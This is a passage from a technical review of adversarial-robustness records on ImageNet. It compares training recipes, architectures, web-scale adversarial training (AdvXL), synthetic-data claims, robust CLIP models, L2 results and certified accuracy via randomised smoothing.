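| + weight averaging | 55.6 | +0.2 |

Mixup blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion, so a picture that is 70 percent terrier and 30 percent goldfish gets a label with the same split. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute the gain to reduced overfitting, since adversarial training easily adapts to particular attack patterns. Label smoothing moves a little of the label's probability to the wrong classes, and weight averaging uses a running average of the network's weights instead of the latest ones. Weight decay lowered the score by 0.7 to 1.7 points, although Debenedetti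 and colleagues had used it heavily.

Only Mixup has a clearly measurable effect. With 1,000 test images, RandAugment's gain is ten images, which would be statistically significant only if the two models' results differed on fewer than about 26 images. The gain is five images from label smoothing and two from weight averaging. Singh and colleagues likewise saw little or no benefit from weight averaging and almost none from changing the amount of label smoothing.

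These results roughly divide the 17.9-point gap between the two Swin-B models, which reach 38.30 percent for Mo and colleagues and 56.16 percent for Liu, Dong and colleagues. If the components help a Swin-B as much as a Swin-S, they account for at most 6.9 points. The other 11 or so would come mainly from training for 300 epochs instead of ten. Longer training would account for even more if Mo and colleagues already used some of the same augmentation. Their Swin-B's clean accuracy of 74 percent after ten epochs suggests that it started from pretrained weights. If so, the effective difference in training length is smaller than the difference in epochs.

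Pretraining on ImageNet-21K saved time but barely changed the final score. A Swin-B that started from those weights ended at 57.4 percent on the ARES-Bench images, against 57.3 from scratch, but it was already competitive after 100 epochs. This fits the large gains that Singh and colleagues measured from a clean-trained start after only 50 epochs. Other starting points lowered the final score. Starting from SimMIM, which learns to fill in hidden parts of images, lowered it by 1.4 points. Starting from the image half of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, lowered a ViT-B's score by 6.9 points.

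### Which features of the architecture matter

Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a ViT-B, a ConvNeXt-B and a Swin-B, each with 83 to 84 million parameters, using the same recipe. On the ARES-Bench images, the ViT-B reached 49.7 percent, the ConvNeXt-B 56.8 percent and the Swin-B 57.3 percent. Because one of the two best models is convolutional and the other is a transformer, the researchers conclude that attention is not the deciding factor. They instead credit other modern features: input patches, larger convolution kernels, and fewer activation and normalisation layers.

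Input patches are an unlikely explanation, because the ViT-B has them too and did much worse. When Singh and colleagues replaced the patches with a convolutional stem, robust accuracy rose by about one point in the fully trained ConvNeXt-T and by four in the ViT-S. For the ConvNeXt-B, after 50 epochs of training, the two versions differed by two images out of 5,000.

A better candidate explanation for the ViT's disadvantage is that it keeps one resolution throughout, while Swin and ConvNeXt shrink the image in stages. Singh and colleagues also trained a ConvNeXt without these stages, using a convolutional stem and 300 epochs. It scored 45.9 percent, 3.6 points below the staged version, though the staged version had about a quarter more parameters, which may explain part of the gap. The ViT's disadvantage also depends on its training. With convolutional stems and 250 epochs, their ViT-B came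 within 1.5 points of their ConvNeXt-B.

### Why the scores levelled off near 60 percent

By 2023, most of the changes that had produced the earlier gains were in use, and taking them further added little. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B with a stem scored 54.38 percent after 50 epochs and 56.14 after 250. A third attack step raised it to 56.28. Together, the longer training and extra step took nearly seven times as many passes per image and added 1.9 points. The two groups' best models of this size used different architectures and recipes, but the numbers of images they classified robustly differed by only six.

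Larger models still scored higher. The Swin-L has slightly more than twice as many parameters as the Swin-B and scores 3.4 points more. Going from B to L added 2.7 points for Liu, Dong and colleagues' ConvNeXt and 1.6 points for Singh and colleagues' version with a stem, whose L model is listed at 57.70 percent.

The Swin-L's gain may not come from model size alone. Liu, Dong and colleagues list no Swin-L trained only on ImageNet-1K, so theirs probably started from ImageNet-21K weights. Reports of its training schedule differ, with Reznik and colleagues giving 300 epochs and *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* giving 100 for Liu and Dong's Swin recipe. Size is still the most likely cause, since the larger pretraining set barely improved the Swin-B.

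MIMIR, the last entry in the record table, uses masked images in pretraining. Its Swin-L leads by only six images, which is too few to be meaningful, and its Swin-B scores 55.90 percent, 13 images below the Swin-B from Liu, Dong and colleagues. The corrected MeanSparse score did not rise above the plateau either.

If each further doubling in size had added 3.4 points, as the step from Swin-B to Swin-L did, a network would have needed about 1.9 billion parameters to reach 71 percent. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from only two networks. In 2024, Wang and colleagues reported 71.0 percent with one billion parameters, after scaling up the training data along with the network.

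## Web-scale training and the first scores above 70 percent

The record models up to 2023 learned almost entirely from ImageNet's own images. AdvXL, a training framework from Wang and colleagues, added more than a billion web images and used plain vision transformers. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, its ViT-H/14 reached 69.8 percent robust accuracy and its larger ViT-g/14 reached 71.0 percent, both with a clean accuracy of 83.9 percent. The Swin-L from Liu, Dong and colleagues had scored 59.56 percent, so the ViT-g/14 withstands attack on about 570 more of the 5,000 RobustBench images. That lead is too large to be explained by sampling error, but it is less clear how much of it comes from the larger network, the extra data, the longer training or the larger test images.

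### Small images first

Adversarial training on billions of full-size images, with several attack steps for each, would take far too much computation. Wang and colleagues therefore split the training into a long first stage on shrunken images with weak attacks and a short second stage on full-size images with stronger attacks. By default, the first stage uses 112 × 112 pixel images and one attack step, and the second uses 224 × 224 pixel images and three steps. Halving an image's width and height leaves a transformer with a quarter as many patches to process, which cuts the computation to about a quarter.

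The team tested several ways of saving computation on a ViT-B/16, using only ImageNet-1K. The scores below were measured after the second stage, which was the same for every row.

| Images in the first stage | Relative compute | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 1.0 | 75.5 | 54.5 |
| 160 pixels | 0.5 | 74.7 | 53.9 |
| 112 pixels | 0.25 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| 96 pixels | 0.18 | 70.0 | 49.9 |
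| 224 pixels, half the patches hidden at random | 0.5 | 72.0 | 51.9 |
| 224 pixels, three quarters hidden at random | 0.25 | 67.3 | 46.5 |
| 224 pixels, all but one block hidden (a quarter kept) | 0.25 | 70.6 | 49.3 |

Shrinking the image worked better than hiding parts of it, presumably because a small picture still shows the whole object. Weak attacks did no harm in the first stage, where one step and three steps both led to 52.5 percent. In the second stage, three steps gave 1.9 points more than one. Without the second stage, the network trained at 112 pixels scored 39.3 percent, 13.2 points less than with 20 epochs of full-size training.

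The record runs departed from the defaults. They began with 5.12 billion samples at 84 pixels and two attack steps, or about four passes through the web collection. They then used 38.4 million samples at 224 pixels and 6.4 million at 336, or 30 and 5 passes through ImageNet-1K. At 84 pixels, a ViT-H/14 divides the image into only 36 patches, as the ViT-B/16 in the table does at 96 pixels, the setting that lowered its score by 4.6 points. The models therefore learned less from each image than they might have, but could process many more images for the same computation.

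### Captions in place of labels

The web pictures come from DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion images with captions, filtered from 12.8 billion pairs. They have no class labels, so Wang and colleagues used the text half of a CLIP-type model to turn each caption into a list of numbers, or vector. The image network learns to produce a similar vector for the matching picture. With *u* for the image vectors and *v* for the caption vectors, all scaled to length one, the loss for a batch of *n* pairs is

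$$
L=-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]
$$

The first term rewards picking the right caption for each image, and the second rewards picking the right image for each caption. The network also learns τ, which sets how strongly the loss reacts to small differences in similarity.

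The first term is ordinary cross-entropy with the batch's captions as the classes, so adversarial training needs little adjustment. An attack might, for example, alter a photograph of a goldfish so that it matches the caption of a fire engine more closely. The text encoder stays fixed during training, and its size hardly affects robust accuracy. A ViT-L/16 scored 62.2 or 62.3 percent under PGD-20 with three different text encoder sizes.

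### Separating model, data and schedule

Wang and colleagues list eight runs of increasing scale, all without the 336-pixel stage. Every run ended with 38.4 million samples at 224 pixels and three attack steps. Compute is in units of 10¹⁹ operations.

| Model | Main training data | First-stage samples | Compute | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 0.5 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
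| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 1.7 | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 5.7 | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 1.7 | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 3.4 | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 8.1 | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 8.8 | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 38.6 | 83.3 | 68.2 |

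LAION-400M is another collection of web images with captions, about a third the size of DataComp-1B.

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models need larger training sets to be worthwhile. On ImageNet-1K, going from ViT-L to ViT-H more than tripled the compute but added only 0.2 points of PGD-20 accuracy. On ImageNet-21K, with the longer schedule, the same change added 2.2 points. Their conclusion seems right, although the ViT-H runs also used smaller patches and an extra attack step in the first stage, and the ViT-H run on ImageNet-21K used 84-pixel images instead of 112-pixel ones.

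In the table's cleanest comparison, switching the ViT-L from ImageNet-1K to ImageNet-21K added 1.4 points with the same number of samples and compute. The network saw each picture about 20 times instead of 200. Earlier groups had gained almost nothing from ImageNet-21K, but they used it only for ordinary pretraining. AdvXL also uses adversarial training on the extra pictures, which may be why the larger dataset helps.

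Tripling the number of ImageNet-21K samples then added another 2.2 points. Wang and colleagues had found in preliminary tests that longer training on ImageNet-1K brought diminishing returns, so more varied data seems to make long training more useful.

Five changes connect the smallest run to the largest, and their gains add up to the full 15.7 points:

| Change | Compute | Gain in PGD-20 (points) | Gain per doubling of compute |
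|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B to ViT-L, on ImageNet-1K | × 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet-1K to ImageNet-21K | × 1.0 | 1.4 | no extra compute |
| 256 to 789 million samples | × 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| ViT-L to ViT-H | × 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| ImageNet-21K to DataComp-1B, 5.12 billion samples | × 4.8 | 7.7 | 3.4 |

Half of the gain comes from the last step, the move to web data, which is also the hardest to explain from the table. This step changed the source of the images, multiplied the number of samples by 6.5 and replaced labels with captions, all at once. Dividing the 7.7 points among these changes would require a ViT-H trained on DataComp-1B for only 789 million samples, or on ImageNet-21K for 5.12 billion. Wang and colleagues report no sign of saturation in their long training run, but they list no shorter run on the same data to show whether the gains were slowing.

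Scale also changed the ranking of architectures. On ImageNet-1K, a ConvNeXt-B trained in the same two stages beat the ViT-B by 1.7 points under PGD-20. With LAION-400M added, the ViT-L beat a ConvNeXt-L by 3.7 points. The plain transformer's disadvantage in earlier work therefore seems to have come partly from too little data. Swin was hard to test because its last layers work in windows of 7 × 7 positions, and a 112-pixel image gives them only 3 × 3.

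### Why this is not a scaling law

Compute rises about 77-fold, or 6.3 doublings, from the smallest run to the largest, and PGD-20 accuracy rises by an average of 2.5 points per doubling. This average is a poor forecast because the rate for single steps ranges from 0.1 points per doubling (ViT-L to ViT-H on ImageNet-1K) to 3.4, and one gain required no extra compute. The ViT-H on ImageNet-1K even scored 3.4 points lower than the ViT-L with the long ImageNet-21K schedule, despite using two thirds more compute.

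The rate can't stay constant for long, because robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. At 2.5 points per doubling, the largest run's robust accuracy would reach its clean accuracy after six more doublings. Clean accuracy would probably rise too, but it also has a limit.

A proper scaling law requires fitting a curve to many runs that vary one quantity at a time. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) did this for CIFAR-10, varying model size, the amount of data and the quality of synthetic images. According to its fitted curves, earlier record models had used more compute than their robustness required. A more efficient setup then beat the previous record with 20 percent less training compute, and the best model reached 74 percent under AutoAttack. AdvXL's eight runs provide nothing comparable, so it is unclear from them whether 5.12 billion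 samples was a sensible amount for a ViT-H, or whether a smaller network with more data would have done better.

### What the 11-point lead consists of

Two published scores for the ViT-H/14 give a rough idea of what the 336-pixel stage contributed. Before that stage, what appears to be the same network scored 68.2 percent under PGD-20. Afterwards it scored 69.8 percent under AutoAttack. Swin-L scored 1.6 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD, according to figures confirmed by Reznik and colleagues. If the gap is about the same for the ViT-H/14, it would have scored about 66.6 percent under AutoAttack at 224 pixels.

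On that estimate, about 7 of the 11.4 points come from the ViT-H/14's lead over Swin-L at equal image size. The final, 336-pixel stage adds about 3 points, though it took only about 2.5 percent of the ViT-H/14's total compute. Moving to ViT-g/14 adds another 1.2.

Older networks would also have gained some accuracy from larger images. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L, for example, scores 57.7 percent with 224-pixel images and 59.4 percent with 320-pixel ones, using the same weights, according to Wang and colleagues. If Swin-L gained as much, AdvXL's lead would shrink to just under 10 points, and fine-tuning Swin-L at the larger size might narrow it further.

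The last 1.2 points of robust accuracy, or 60 images, came from replacing the ViT-H/14 with the ViT-g/14, which left clean accuracy unchanged. The published table lists the ViT-H/14 with 304 million parameters, almost certainly a misprint. Both models followed the same schedule, and the ViT-g/14 took 1.6 times as much compute (63.4 against 39.6 in the units above). Compute per image is roughly proportional to the number of parameters at a given number of patches, so the ViT-g/14's 1,013 million parameters imply about 633 million for the ViT-H/14. That is the normal size for this model, whereas 304 million is normal for a ViT-L/16. The final step therefore increased the number of parameters by about 60 percent, rather than tripling it as the table suggests.

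The ViT-g/14 took about 12 times the compute that Wang and colleagues calculate for Swin-L. This ratio is approximate because their Swin-L figure assumes 300 epochs without pretraining, and accounts of its training differ on both points. Their ViT-g/14 total also seems to leave out the earlier training of the text encoder. They add that full resolution and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much compute as their method. That factor is right if full resolution means 336 pixels, with 16 times as many pixels per image as at 84 and four passes per image instead of three. At 224 pixels, the factor would be closer to 10.

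AdvXL doesn't seem to be a better way of training at the older scale. Its ViT-H on ImageNet-21K used more compute than Swin-L is estimated to have used and reached 60.5 percent under PGD-20, which probably means about 59 percent under AutoAttack, roughly Swin-L's level. The small images and weak attacks help by making a much larger run practical. The 71.0 percent therefore comes from conventional adversarial training on about a thousand times as many different pictures as ImageNet-1K contains, not from a new defence in the usual sense.

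Wang and colleagues measured the AutoAttack scores themselves, but they have released the weights of both networks and the script that runs the attack, so anyone with enough hardware can repeat the test. It would be a large job, because running AutoAttack on the ViT-g/14 at 336 pixels would take very roughly a third of the computation used to train Swin-L.

### A later claim of 71.54 percent

In October 2025, Wu, Huang and colleagues reported 71.54 percent accuracy on ImageNet-1K under AutoAttack in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*. They studied how robustness changes with the amount of synthetic training data and model size. They noticed that during training the loss oscillated and the network then overfitted to the attacks, and they proposed ways to reduce this.

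If the limit was the usual 4/255, 71.54 percent is the highest published figure found in a search on 4 December 2026. The search was not exhaustive, so a higher one may exist. The score is consistent with the RobustBench image set, because it is exactly 3,577 images out of 5,000 and would be impossible on a sample of 1,000.

Two groups appear to have reached about 71 percent, with neither clearly ahead. The claimed lead over AdvXL is about 27 images, or half a point. It would be statistically significant only if the two networks' results differed on fewer than about 190 images, and they probably differ on more. Input size could matter just as much, since larger test images have raised scores by one or two points.

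Wu and colleagues' method would matter more than their score, because if generated images can replace a billion web photographs, robust training no longer depends on collections such as DataComp-1B. But *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) argues that generated training images can resemble the test images closely enough to inflate robustness scores, and this objection needs an answer first. The test images that benefited most from synthetic data were those with the closest matches in it. Training on only the most similar 1 percent of the synthetic images gave about as much robustness as training on all of them.

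The experiment suggests that some of the measured gain would disappear on new photographs. It doesn't show that any particular score is invalid, because picking out that 1 percent requires looking at the test set, which ordinary developers don't do. Testing the 71.54 percent model on freshly collected images, such as ImageNet-V2, would show how much of its gain disappears.

### Large-scale pretraining without attacks

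AdvXL uses adversarial training from the start. The evidence so far suggests that the shortcut of taking an existing network, trained on web-scale data in the ordinary way, and adding adversarial training only at the end loses most of the benefit.

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, adversarially trained a ViT-B/16 and a ConvNeXt-B at 4/255, starting from DINOv3 networks pretrained on a very large collection of unlabeled images. They generated 4 million synthetic images for this training and added a second training signal. A small extra module compares the classifier's internal features for an attacked image with those that a frozen diffusion model computes for the same picture, and the loss falls as the two become more alike. Diffusion models learn to remove noise, so their features should depend less on fine detail that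 an attacker can exploit.

The ConvNeXt-B reached 56.42 percent under AutoAttack, with a clean accuracy of 76.30 percent. Three years earlier, Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem, trained only on ImageNet-1K, had scored 56.28 percent, a difference of seven images. Huang and colleagues find that their extra signal improves adversarial training in like-for-like comparisons, so the method may well help. But even with a much stronger starting point and 4 million extra images, a network of this size scored barely higher than in 2023. This is consistent with the poor results that Liu, Dong and colleagues had with CLIP as a starting point.

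### Zero-shot scores of robust CLIP models

CLIP-type models can classify ImageNet pictures without any training on ImageNet labels. The evaluator turns each class name into a caption, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and the model picks the caption whose vector is closest to the image's. Researchers call the result a zero-shot score. Zero-shot scores belong in a separate ranking from the scores above, which all come from models trained on ImageNet labels.

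An ordinary CLIP model has no robustness at 4/255. Two earlier methods, TeCoA and FARE, make a trained CLIP model more robust through brief adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet images. TeCoA also uses the class names, while FARE uses only the images. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), two of whom also worked on AdvXL, instead trained a CLIP model called ΔCLIP adversarially from the start on DataComp-1B. Training had three stages, going from 112-pixel images with two attack steps to 336-pixel images with four. The scores below are percentages, and the number after TeCoA or FARE is the perturbation limit used in fine-tuning, in units of 1/255.

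| Model | Adversarial training | Clean ImageNet accuracy | Robust ImageNet accuracy, 4/255 | Clean ObjectNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | none | 76.6 | 0 | 71.7 |
| TeCoA-2, ViT-L/14 | short, on ImageNet | 80.1 | 35.7 | 47.6 |
| TeCoA-4, ViT-L/14 | short, on ImageNet | 74.9 | 42.5 | 39.6 |
| FARE-2, ViT-L/14 | short, on ImageNet | 74.5 | 17.4 | 53.4 |
| FARE-4, ViT-L/14 | short, on ImageNet | 70.8 | 35.4 | 43.9 |
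| ΔCLIP, ViT-H/14 at 336 pixels | full, on DataComp-1B | 74.8 | 60.0 | 63.3 |

ΔCLIP leads the best fine-tuned model by 17.5 points. Some of that lead must come from its larger network and larger images. But the comparison favours the older methods, TeCoA and FARE, in one respect, because they were trained on ImageNet images. Only ΔCLIP's ImageNet score is strictly zero-shot. The short fine-tuning also weakens the model's other abilities. TeCoA-4 keeps nearly all of CLIP's clean accuracy on ImageNet but loses 32 points on ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects photographed in unusual positions, while ΔCLIP loses 8.

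ΔCLIP's 60.0 percent is about level with Swin-L's 59.56, although ΔCLIP was trained without ImageNet labels. It doesn't belong in the record table with Swin-L because its test followed earlier work on CLIP rather than the RobustBench procedure. A comparison with AdvXL's ViT-H/14 is more informative, because both networks have the same basic architecture, were trained on the same web pictures and finished training at 336 pixels. AdvXL's scores 9.8 points higher under attack and 9.1 points higher on clean images. The two also differed in captions, losses and attack strengths, but most of the gap probably comes from AdvXL's last 35 passes through ImageNet-1K. If so, AdvXL's scores near 70 percent depend on training on the benchmark's classes as well as on web-scale data.

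## Records under L2 limits

AdvXL's largest network also has the highest L2 score in the published comparisons, 70.4 percent at a budget of 2. A record is harder to establish here than at 4/255 because RobustBench has no L2 table for ImageNet and papers use different budgets, mostly 2 or 3. The comparisons also mix networks trained against L2 changes with networks trained only against L-infinity changes.

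The L2 version of PGD differs from the L-infinity version in two places. It steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign, so the values that matter most to the classifier change most. If the total change becomes too long, it shrinks the whole change instead of cutting back single values:

$$
\delta\leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(\delta+\alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\delta L}{\|\nabla_\delta L\|_2}\right),\qquad \Pi_\varepsilon(v)=v\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{\varepsilon}{\|v\|_2}\right)
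$$

### ResNets trained against L2 changes

The Robustness library from MadryLab, a research group at MIT, includes a ResNet-50 trained at an L2 budget of 3. The library's developers tested this model and an ordinary ResNet-50 with 100 steps of PGD at four budgets. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Clean | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, L2-trained | 57.9 | 54.4 | 50.7 | 43.0 | 35.1 |
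| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Raising the L2 limit from 2 to 3 lowers the same network's accuracy under the same attack by eight points. Many of the models in this section differ by less than that, so scores measured at different limits cannot be ranked together.

The L2-trained network scored 35.16 percent at budget 3 against a 20-step attack and 35.09 percent against a 100-step attack. MadryLab took the small difference as a reason not to try more steps. More steps of the same attack would have found little, but AutoAttack lowered the score to 28.3 percent when Croce and Hein ran it on 1,000 images.

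The stronger attack explains perhaps half of that 6.8-point drop. Croce and Hein's 1,000 images were harder for this network, which had a clean accuracy of 55.3 percent on them against 57.9 percent on the full validation set. On those images, its robust accuracy was 31.5 percent under untargeted APGD on cross-entropy. The full AutoAttack lowered that by 3.2 points to 28.3 percent, and targeted APGD alone gave the same result. If the correction is similar at budget 2, the network's AutoAttack score there would be just under 40 percent, but nobody seems to have published one.

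Salman and colleagues trained a larger family of ResNets for their transfer study, at L2 budgets of up to 5. At budget 3, their ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 62.8 percent, and a version four times as wide has 69.7 percent. The wider network might well be more accurate under attack than MadryLab's, but it appears to have no AutoAttack score.

Researchers were still using these networks in 2025, when Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich compared them in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* to test whether robust networks converge on the same solution. They trained most of their other models themselves but took the ImageNet ones from Salman and colleagues. The L2-trained series therefore more or less stops with the ResNets of 2019 and 2020. It is an open question how well a modern transformer would do after L2 training at this scale.

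### L-infinity training, L2 test

The second series is longer and more recent. Singh and colleagues trained their networks only against L-infinity changes but also tested them, along with earlier networks, at an L2 budget of 2 and an L1 budget of 75. Wang and colleagues used the same budgets for AdvXL. The table combines both groups' AutoAttack scores, in percent, ordered by L2 accuracy. AdvXL's test images were presumably 336 pixels wide, as in its last training stage.

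| Model | Image size | Clean | L-infinity, 4/255 | L2, 2 | L1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 224 | 65.9 | 33.2 | 18.9 | 3.8 |
| RobArch-L (a redesigned ResNet) | 224 | 73.5 | 48.9 | 39.5 | 14.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem | 224 | 77.0 | 57.7 | 47.0 | 22.2 |
| Swin-B | 224 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 47.9 | 23.9 |
| XCiT-L12 | 224 | 73.8 | 47.6 | 49.4 | 23.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B with convolutional stem | 224 | 75.2 | 56.3 | 49.4 | 23.6 |
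| ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem | 320 | 78.2 | 59.4 | 56.2 | 33.8 |
| ViT-B with convolutional stem | 224 | 76.3 | 54.7 | 56.3 | 32.1 |
| AdvXL ViT-H/14 | 336 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 46.0 |
| AdvXL ViT-g/14 | 336 | 83.9 | 71.0 | 70.4 | 46.7 |

A ResNet-50 is much more robust to L2 attacks if it was trained against them. One trained against L-infinity attacks has 18.9 percent robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 2, probably about half that of the L2-trained version. Newer ConvNeXt and Swin networks are more robust to L2 attacks than the L2-trained ResNet-50, even when they were trained without such attacks.

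L-infinity scores predict the L2 ranking poorly. The XCiT-L12 trails the ConvNeXt-B by nearly nine points under the L-infinity limit of 4/255 but ties with it under L2. The ViT-B also trails the ConvNeXt-B under L-infinity, yet it leads by almost seven points under L2.

The 2021 paper *Are Transformers More Robust than CNNs?* argued that the two kinds of network are about equally robust if their size and training are similar. Singh and colleagues' comparison also includes a small transformer and a ResNet-50 from that paper. The claim holds at an L-infinity limit of 4/255, where the transformer's robust accuracy is 36.6 percent and the ResNet's is 35.5 percent. But at an L2 limit of 2, the transformer's is 41.4 percent and the ResNet's is 18.2 percent.

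The convolutional stem also raises L2 accuracy more than L-infinity accuracy. It adds 10.4 points under L2 and 0.9 under L-infinity in the fully trained ConvNeXt-T, and 12.9 and 4.1 in the ViT-S. InternImage, a newer network, already has a convolutional stem. When Singh and colleagues replaced it with patches, L-infinity accuracy stayed the same but accuracy under the other two limits fell. They list the reason as an open question. The benefit also seems to shrink as networks get larger, since the ConvNeXt-B gained only 1.5 points under L2 after 50 epochs.

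Training changes that raise L-infinity accuracy can lower L2 accuracy. When Singh and colleagues extended the training of their ConvNeXt-B from 50 to 250 epochs, its L-infinity accuracy rose by 1.8 points and its L2 accuracy fell by 0.9. Heavy augmentation raised the L-infinity accuracy of a ConvNeXt-T without the stem by 4.9 points but lowered its L2 accuracy by 4.3. Some of the L-infinity gain seems to be specific to the attack used in training.

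Against that background, AdvXL's result is impressive, because its scores rose under all three limits. Wang and colleagues conclude that scale protects a network against kinds of attack it was not trained on. They report a lead of 14.2 points for L2 and 12.9 for L1 over the previous best, which in both cases was the ConvNeXt-L at 320 pixels. Their table leaves out the ViT-B with a convolutional stem, which had reached 56.3 percent at 224 pixels. Including it would change the L2 margin by only 0.1 points, but it matters a great deal for explaining that margin, because the two networks were attacked with the same budget on images of very different size.

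### The same budget on a larger image

Unlike an L-infinity limit, an L2 budget has to cover the whole image. If an attacker spreads a budget ε evenly over *d* colour values, each value changes by

$$
\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt d}
$$

A larger image has more values to share the budget, so each one gets less:

| Image size | Colour values | Budget of 2, spread evenly (steps on the 0–255 scale) | Budget needed for the same change per value as at 224 pixels |
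|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 150,528 | 1.31 | 2.00 |
| 320 | 307,200 | 0.92 | 2.86 |
| 336 | 338,688 | 0.88 | 3.00 |

Suppose a faint pattern fools the network at 224 pixels and has an L2 length of 2, the most the limit allows. Enlarged to 336 pixels at the same contrast, the pattern has a length of 3, so the attacker has to fade it by a third.

The two rows for the ConvNeXt-L show the size of the effect, because the weights are identical. Going from 224 to 320 pixels raised L2 accuracy by 9.2 points, while clean accuracy rose by only 1.2 and L-infinity accuracy by 1.7. A rough calculation reproduces the jump. At 224 pixels the network loses 30 points between clean images and budget 2, or 15 per unit of budget. A budget of 2 at 320 pixels corresponds to 1.4 at 224, and

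$$
77.0-1.4\times 15=56.0
$$

The measured score is 56.2. The estimate is closer to it than the method justifies, since the method assumes that accuracy falls linearly with budget and ignores the gain in clean accuracy. The linear assumption is reasonable, as MadryLab's L2-trained ResNet loses between 7 and 8 points per unit of budget across its whole table. Singh and colleagues reached the same conclusion in their own tests, where higher resolution brought only a marginal gain when they increased the L2 budget in line with the image's width.

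So the ConvNeXt-L at 320 pixels is hardly more robust in this sense than at 224. It sat an easier test.

How much of AdvXL's lead comes from its higher input resolution depends on the model it is compared with. Against the ConvNeXt-L, resolution accounts for less than a point, because 320 pixels is close to AdvXL's 336, but that model's family does comparatively badly under L2. The ViT-B uses 224 pixels, so a fair budget for AdvXL would be 3 instead of 2. AdvXL's ViT-g/14 loses 13.5 points up to budget 2, or just under 7 per unit. At that rate, it would score about 63 or 64 percent at budget 3, and its lead over the ViT-B would be around 7 points instead of 14.

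By this estimate, image size accounts for about half of the advance over the best 224-pixel network. The other half is similar in size to AdvXL's 7.6-point lead in clean accuracy. A direct test at a budget of 3 would be better than this estimate, and it is possible because the weights are public.

L1 budgets are in principle even more sensitive to image size, because the average change per value is the budget divided by the number of values. A budget of 75 therefore allows less than half as much average change at 336 pixels as at 224. The ConvNeXt-L gained 11.6 points under L1 from its larger images. But the straight-line method predicts about 50 percent for that network at 320 pixels, far above the measured 33.8. One reason may be that L1 attacks concentrate on a few values, so the average over all values describes them poorly.

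AdvXL's 46.7 percent accuracy under the L1 attack is good evidence of robustness to unseen changes, since it is 12.9 points higher than that of a network tested at almost the same image size. That robustness is only partial, though, because AdvXL loses 37 points to the L1 attack, compared with about 13 to either the L2 or the L-infinity attack. Training against several norms at once could reduce this gap, but Singh and colleagues note that it gives worse results under each norm than training for that norm alone.

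### Certified accuracy

The scores so far are all upper estimates. For L2 limits there is also a practical way to get a lower bound on ImageNet, called randomised smoothing. It starts from an ordinary classifier *f* and builds a new one, *g*, that takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image:

$$
g(x)=\arg\max_c\ P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)
$$

Here η is random noise with standard deviation σ in every colour value. Suppose the correct class wins a share *p* of the votes. An attacker who shifts the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The old and new clouds overlap heavily if the shift is short compared with the noise, so the vote cannot change much. In the worst case, the correct class keeps a share of

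$$
\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)
$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The correct class still wins as long as this share is above one half, which holds for every change shorter than

$$
R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)
$$

With σ = 1, a class that wins 84.1 percent of the votes is safe up to a radius of 1. A radius of 2 requires 97.7 percent of the votes, and a radius of 3 requires 99.87 percent. The argument makes no assumptions about the network's internals, so it works for any architecture, and it doesn't depend on an attack having failed.

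Evaluators cannot compute *p* exactly, so they sample the noise and use a conservative lower estimate. With 100,000 noisy copies per image and 99.9 percent confidence, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ even if every copy gets the same label. Noise of σ = 0.5 therefore cannot certify a radius of 2. Larger radii need heavier noise, which makes the photograph harder to recognise. At σ = 1, the standard deviation of the noise equals the full range from black to white.

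Certified accuracy at radius *R* is the share of images that *g* labels correctly with a certificate of at least *R*. Two well-known results give the scale on ImageNet, in percent:

| Work | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* | 54.3 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

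In 2019, Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy images. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a pretrained diffusion model to remove the noise before a pretrained classifier labeled the images, with no further training. Later methods have reported higher figures.

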